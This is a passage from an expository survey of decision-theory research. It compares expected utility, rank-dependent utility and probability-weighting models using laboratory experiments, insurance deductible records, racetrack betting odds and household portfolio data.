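| Any rule that treats the accounts as equally likely and respects dominance | 44.8% |
| The better of the last two for each person | 50.0% |
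| Any rule that respects dominance for the known chances and treats the unknown accounts alike | 68.2% |

Best-case and worst-case weighting fitted better for 42.9% of people, and a single set of probabilities fitted better for 44.8%. The near tie makes the weighting formula look good, because it has one free parameter besides the utility curve, while the single-set model covers every rule that treats the three accounts alike, including rank-dependent utility.

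But the 42.9% do not look only at extremes. The best-fitting α was usually just above one half, which is mild aversion to ambiguity. The same weights can also be explained in more than one way. For example, weights of ½ on the smaller unknown account, ⅓ on the known account and ⅙ on the larger unknown account could come from someone with α = ¾ who considers any split of the remaining two-thirds probability between the unknown accounts possible, or from a pure pessimist who thinks each unknown chance lies between one sixth and one half.

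Dembo and colleagues compared these results with a matching experiment on 168 people, in which all three accounts had a known chance of one third. Expected utility scored about the same in both. Under risk, however, other theories that respect dominance fitted hardly better than expected utility, so most of the misfit came from choices that were inconsistent or dominated.

This result counts against rank-dependent utility, which needs people to make choices that violate expected utility but still respect dominance. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives unequal weights to three equally likely outcomes, and the effect should have been detectable in 50 choices. The experiment provides much less evidence about insensitivity because the probabilities never varied, so it could not have shown whether someone overvalues a 5% chance and undervalues a 95% chance.

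### The price of flexibility

A theory always fits at least as well as any special case of it, so comparisons of fit usually include a penalty for the number of free parameters. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows that counting parameters can unfairly favour probability weighting. Cueva compared two-parameter versions of expected utility and of a theory with a weighting curve and linear utility. In expected utility, both parameters affect the curvature of utility, so their effects largely overlap. In the other theory, one parameter sets the curvature of the weighting function and the other sets its height.

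Cueva generated 10,000 artificial data sets from each theory, with random errors, and checked how often each method identified the right one. When the data came from the weighting theory, every method identified it at least 99% of the time. When they came from expected utility, the methods using the two standard penalties identified it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Testing predictions on data left out of the estimation raised this to 68%.

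Cueva's alternative measures flexibility directly. For every set of answers that the experiment could have produced, take the highest probability that the theory can give it with its best parameters. Adding these up and taking the logarithm gives the penalty. A theory that could fit almost anything has a large sum and pays for it:

score = −log(probability of the actual data at the best parameters) + penalty

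The rule selects the theory with the lowest score. The penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the weighting theory, so the rule selects the weighting theory only if it makes the data at least about 26 times as probable as expected utility does. The rule correctly identified each theory 99% of the time.

When Cueva applied the stricter test to real data, the certainty equivalents from Bruhin and colleagues' experiments, it favoured simple models with probability weighting over fuller versions of prospect theory. The extra parts of prospect theory may not be worth including for these data, but probability weighting is. Because the gambles had only two outcomes, the result is not evidence about whether weights depend on the rank of outcomes.

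### Thousands of choice problems

In 2021 Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues collected online participants' choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles, enough data to make overfitting less of a concern with flexible models. They trained neural networks to find the utility and weighting curves that best predicted the choices. Models with a learned weighting curve beat expected utility, but a network that let the value of one gamble depend on the other did better than any model that valued each gamble separately. Their best interpretable model blends two utility curves and two weighting curves, in proportions that vary from problem to problem.

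Wakker concedes that separate weighting may fit as well as rank-dependent weighting in data like these, where gambles have no more than about four outcomes. But separate weighting can value a gamble with a hundred outcomes at several times its best payoff. Adding a penalty for the number of outcomes doesn't fix this, because a penalty that lowers the value of gambles with a few outcomes too little will still leave absurd values for gambles with a hundred.

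Some of the most accurate predictions since then have come from a model with no weighting curve. Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people combine an estimate of a gamble's average payout with a few imagined draws from it. In some of these draws, they treat all outcomes as equally likely. In a two-outcome gamble, a prize with a 1% chance comes up half the time in those draws, so the model predicts that people overweight long shots and respond weakly to probability. In 2025 Plonsky and colleagues fed the parts of this model into a machine-learning program, and the program predicted the choices in Peterson's data better than neural networks trained on the choices alone.

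A model that assumes people imagine draws can predict their choices well even if they don't, just as an inverse-S curve can fit their choices even if they don't transform probabilities. Shubatt and Yang's noisy expected utility model also predicted choices better than cumulative prospect theory.

### Which models pass which tests

The table shows which rules can produce four of the results:

| | Overvaluing long shots | No effect of rank on trade-offs | Choices change when a branch is listed twice | Value drops when an outcome becomes two similar ones |
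|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | no | yes | no | no |
| Rank-dependent utility | yes | no | no | no |
| Separate weighting | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Birnbaum's model | yes | no | yes | only for the worse outcome |
| Expected utility with a cost for extra outcomes | no | yes | no | yes |

Bernheim and Sprenger propose weighting each probability separately and adding a penalty for extra outcomes. This rule passes all four tests, but it gives absurd values to gambles with many outcomes. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite Quiggin's proof that, under mild assumptions, rank-dependent weighting is the only kind that never violates dominance. An economist modelling a market has good reason to keep rank-dependent weighting, because other traders could exploit a blatantly dominated choice. There is no such reason to keep it when predicting how a person will answer a short question about three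 amounts.

This matters less for choices with few outcomes. A homeowner who insures against a fire faces roughly two, and the models mostly agree that a small chance of the worse one gets too much weight. The models differ more over shares, which have hundreds of possible returns. Bernheim and Sprenger note that a well-known explanation of why investors overpay for lottery-like shares treats 60 past monthly returns as equally likely. Separate weighting would give each month the same weight, so the best months would not be overweighted. The explanation therefore needs rank dependence, which has the weakest laboratory support of any part of the theory.

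## Insurance, betting and market records

Experimenters can tell people the probabilities, but a driver choosing an insurance policy isn't told her chance of having an accident. To infer decision weights from her choice, researchers have to estimate that chance and assume she knew it. However, insurance and betting records show what people do with their own money, and most of these people are not students.

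### Insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of each claim that customers pay themselves, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from one company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose separate deductibles for collisions, for other damage to the car, such as theft or fire ("comprehensive" cover), and for the home. They used only each household's first choices, because people may renew a policy without thinking.

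To estimate the chance of a claim, Barseghyan and colleagues used the company's full records, more than 1.2 million household-years each for cars and homes. They estimated how the number of claims per year depended on characteristics such as location, then adjusted each household's figure for its own claims. If a household expects λ claims a year, its chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). The last row but one of this table multiplies the average chance by $250:

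| | Collision | Comprehensive | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a claim in a year | 6.9% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Average extra premium for a $250 deductible instead of $500 | $54 | $30 | $56 |
| Average saving on claims | $17 | $5 | $21 |
| Households with a deductible of $250 or less | 26% | 53% | 31% |

Many households thus paid several times the average saving. They may have overweighted the chance of a claim, or they may have had a sharply curved utility function. We can distinguish these explanations because the menus had more than two deductibles. Suppose two households each have a 5% chance of a claim and would each pay $50, twice the average saving, to cut a deductible from $1,000 to $500. One treats 5% as 10% and values money at face value, so it would pay another $25 to go down to $250. The other weights the chance correctly but minds large losses more, and would pay only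 $18.61 for the same reduction.

The estimated weights were 0.08 for a 2% chance of a claim, 0.11 for 5% and 0.16 for 10%. The overweighting is large, but between 2% and 10% an extra percentage point of probability still adds about 0.9 points of weight, so insensitivity within this range is mild. Expected utility can match the average choice only with a very curved utility function, and it then makes people respond too strongly to the chance of a claim. This is what a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500:

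| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Best-fitting expected utility | Estimated weights and utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 12.5% | $63 | $154 | $114 |

Loss aversion alone does not explain the weights either. In one version of the theory, people feel a claim as a loss compared with what they expected, so a probability p gets a weight of p + Λp(1 − p), where Λ measures loss aversion. Matching the estimated weight at 2% requires a Λ of about 3.2, but that value would give a 10% chance a weight of 0.39.

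The study's main weakness is that mistaken beliefs would produce the same choices. A household that knows its risk is 2% but gives it a weight of 0.08 chooses the same deductible as one that believes its risk is 8%. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the case for educating people about their risks is much stronger if their beliefs are wrong. Beliefs may play some part, because when they let households differ separately for each type of cover, the differences were much larger for comprehensive cover, where claims are rarest. They suggest that people may judge frequent events more accurately.

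The estimates also assume that households make the three choices separately, ignore the possibility of a second claim and don't take more care because of a high deductible. Barseghyan and colleagues checked several of their assumptions, and the weights changed little. But the model's random error is large enough to change a household's choice about half the time. The $500 deductible was also the most popular for all three types of cover, and any households that chose it out of habit would seem insensitive to their chance of a claim.

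Results from other insurance records are mixed. Cicchetti and Dubin (1994) fitted rank-dependent utility to purchases of insurance for telephone wiring and found little evidence of probability weighting.

### Long shots at the racetrack

At most racetracks in the United States, the bettors set the odds. The track keeps about 18% of the money bet and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. A winning bet at 100/1 returns $101 per dollar, including the stake. If bettors backed horses in proportion to their chances of winning, a bet on any horse would return about 82 cents per dollar on average.

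Snowberg and Wolfers (*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, 2010) analysed 6.4 million starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61%. At that last rate of loss, a 100/1 horse wins once in 259 races (0.39/101). After allowing for the track's 18% share, odds of 100/1 would match its chances if it won once in 123 (0.82/101). People therefore bet as if its chance of winning were about twice as high as it is. Australian and British races show the same long-shot bias, though two studies of races in Hong Kong and Japan did not find it.

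Two simple theories, love of risk and overweighting of small chances, fit these returns equally well. Horses at 9/1 return about 82 cents per dollar, so they win 8.2% of the time. If bettors weight the chances correctly, winning at 100/1 must be worth about 21 times as much to them as winning at 9/1, although it pays only ten times as much. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they must treat a 0.39% chance as 0.81%. Either a utility curve or a weighting curve can reproduce any set of returns on simple bets exactly.

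To separate the theories, Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets. An exacta wins if the bettor names the first two horses in order. Horses at 4/1 and 9/1 return about the same per dollar on average. Ignoring the track's share, their odds imply chances of 0.2 and 0.1. If the 4/1 horse wins, the other's chance of coming second is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Someone who distorts each horse's chance but values every dollar equally should price the exacta at 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation gives 44/1 for the reverse order. The actual average odds were 39/1 and 44/1. A risk-loving bettor should accept shorter odds, because an exacta is much less likely to win than a bet on either horse alone.

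Snowberg and Wolfers repeated the comparison for quinellas, in which the bettor picks the first two horses in either order, and trifectas, in which the bettor picks the first three in order.

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, distorted chances | Bets for which distorted chances came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57% | 71% |

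Distorted probabilities predict the odds better than a love of risk does in each comparison, but the errors are still large. The test also depends on how bettors combine probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers note that if bettors calculate the overall probability of an exacta and then distort it, the predicted odds are the same as for risk-loving bettors. Rank-dependent utility normally applies its weighting curve to the overall probability, so the results count against that version as well. The results fit mistaken beliefs about individual horses at least as well as they fit probability weighting, since someone who overrates a horse will carry that error into every bet that includes it.

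### Bettors with different tastes

In *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019) distinguished expected utility from probability weighting using only simple bets, by assuming less about what bettors compare. Snowberg and Wolfers treat the bettor as indifferent between betting and keeping the money. The 2019 model only requires the marginal bettor to be indifferent between two neighbouring horses in the same race. Under expected utility, the odds on two horses then determine the ratio of their chances of winning, regardless of which other horses are running. Under probability weighting, that ratio can also depend on the other horses, so races with different fields help to tell the theories apart.

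The model also lets bettors differ in how much they like long shots. It assumes that they all bet the same amount and know each horse's true chance, though they may weight it. Chiappori and colleagues used 26,525 weekday races at urban tracks in 2001 and looked for the preferences that made the actual winners most probable. In the table, "fit" is the improvement over bettors who care only about the average payout (twice the gain in log-likelihood), and the score subtracts about 10 for each parameter:

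| Model | Parameters | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting curve only | 2 | 50.1 | 29.7 |
| Expected utility, identical bettors | 2 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| Expected utility, varied bettors | 3 | 87.3 | 56.7 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 2 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| General model without expected utility | 1 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

Chiappori and colleagues conclude that probability weighting is crucial and that expected utility fits very poorly, but the evidence in their table is less firm than that. Expected utility fits better than a weighting curve alone, the reverse of what Snowberg and Wolfers found. When bettors are allowed to vary, expected utility has the best fit before the penalty for extra parameters. With a penalty of 2 per parameter, as in another common criterion, it would tie with the general model at 81.3. The stronger objection to expected utility with varied bettors is that its estimates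 violate its assumption that bettors keep the same ranking in their taste for long shots at all odds. This happened for more than half of the marginal bettors.

Inaccurate beliefs may explain the bias without either theory. Chiappori and colleagues cite a model by Gandhi and Serrano-Padial in which bettors care only about average payouts, but about 30% of them have inaccurate beliefs. If 30% of the money in a ten-horse race were spread evenly over the field, for example, every horse would get at least 3% of the money, including one with a 1% chance of winning.

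### How the sizes compare

The direction of these results agrees with the laboratory, but the sizes differ. This table puts Tversky and Kahneman's median curves next to the insurance estimates and to the weighting curve that Snowberg and Wolfers found to fit the win bets closely:

| Probability | Laboratory, gains | Racetrack | Laboratory, losses | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
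| 5% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The insurance weights are close to the laboratory weights for losses but change less with probability. From 2% to 10%, the laboratory curve rises by 0.11 and the insurance curve by 0.07. Barseghyan and colleagues say this is why the usual formulas fit their data badly. The formulas produce curves that climb steeply from zero, while the estimated weights seem to approach a positive value as the probability shrinks. This pattern is closer to the jump in the neo-additive line. However, they have little data below 1% and hardly any above 16%, so they cannot show whether the middle of the curve is flat.

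The distortion is much weaker at the racetrack than in the laboratory, partly because the method removes the track's share and so misses any overweighting that applies equally to all horses. Bettors also see many results, and people who learn from experience tend to give rare outcomes less weight. This explanation fits the insurance data poorly, because households that go years without a claim should then neglect the risk, but these households paid extra to avoid it.

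### Index options and lottery-like shares

Option prices can reveal probability weights in much the same way as betting odds. A call option on a share index pays out if the index ends above an agreed level, so options with different levels work like bets on different results. Kliger and Levy (2009) fitted prospect theory to prices of call options on the S&P 500, the main American share index, and found probability weighting. But Barseghyan and colleagues point out that such studies treat the whole market as one investor. Kliger and Levy also assumed a formula for the weighting curve and did not allow for ordinary risk aversion alongside it. As with horse races, the result depends on what investors believed about the chances, because an index has no official probability of a crash.

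Data on individual investors avoid the assumption of a single representative person. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, measured people's weighting curves in a representative survey and matched the answers to the shares they owned. People with stronger inverse-S weighting tended to own lottery-type shares, which offer a small chance of a very large gain, and to spread their money over too few investments. These habits are linked because diversifying reduces the chance of a very large gain. Someone who puts all her money into one share with a 2% chance of rising twentyfold has a 2% chance of becoming rich, but almost no chance if she spreads the money over fifty such shares.

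*Probability Weighting and Household Portfolio Choice* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the study, adds that people who valued long shots highly in the survey took more company-specific risk, and attributes their choices to preferences instead of poor financial knowledge. This is the best evidence that a curve measured with small gambles is related to larger decisions. It is still a correlation, and a taste for gambling might lead people both to value long shots highly in a survey and to buy speculative shares.

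### Predicting insurance choices

Probability weights measured in the laboratory ought to predict insurance purchases too. If losses count in proportion to their size, Tversky and Kahneman's median student would pay up to 3.1 times the expected loss to insure against a 2% risk, up to 1.7 times for a 10% risk, and less than the expected loss for a 50% risk. The same calculation with one person's weights gives the most that person should pay at each level of risk.

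Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2022), in *Predicting insurance demand from risk attitudes*, tested whether measured risk attitudes predict insurance choices in an experiment with 1,730 people. They measured each person's utility curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty, and used these measurements in 17 standard models, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. The same people then made 12 insurance choices with different prices and chances of loss. Their choices were coherent and somewhat correlated with the measured attitudes, but all 17 models predicted them poorly.

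Noise in the measurements may explain part of this, since a small error in a weight changes the price at which a person should stop buying. Individual valuations were noisy in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But noise can't be the only problem if people also weight the same chance differently in different settings.

The link to real purchases is similarly weak. In the American survey of ambiguity attitudes, people who were more insensitive to likelihood were only slightly more likely to have long-term care insurance.

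### Equal odds in different settings

People can weight the same stated probability differently in different settings. Baars and Goedde-Menke (2022), in *Ignorance illusion in decisions under risk*, had 297 students in Germany value chances of winning about €10 in a ticket lottery, at roulette and at craps, a dice game that few Germans know. The stated chances were the same in all three, from 1% to 99%, and knowing the game could not help anyone win. Even so, students who felt less expert about a game had a more strongly curved weighting function for it. The distortion depended on how expert they felt, so students who knew little but considered themselves experts distorted the probabilities less than well-informed students who considered themselves laymen.

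In a second experiment, Baars and Goedde-Menke told some students that expertise was irrelevant to these decisions, and among them the difference between experts and laymen disappeared. The difference remained in the control groups, for losses as well as gains.

Barseghyan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the amount people will pay for insurance depends on how the policy is presented, even when the loss and its probability stay the same. A single weighting function for known risks cannot produce such differences. The weights estimated from choices of car and home deductibles may therefore poorly predict what the same households would pay for flood or health insurance, and Barseghyan and colleagues advise caution in applying them elsewhere.
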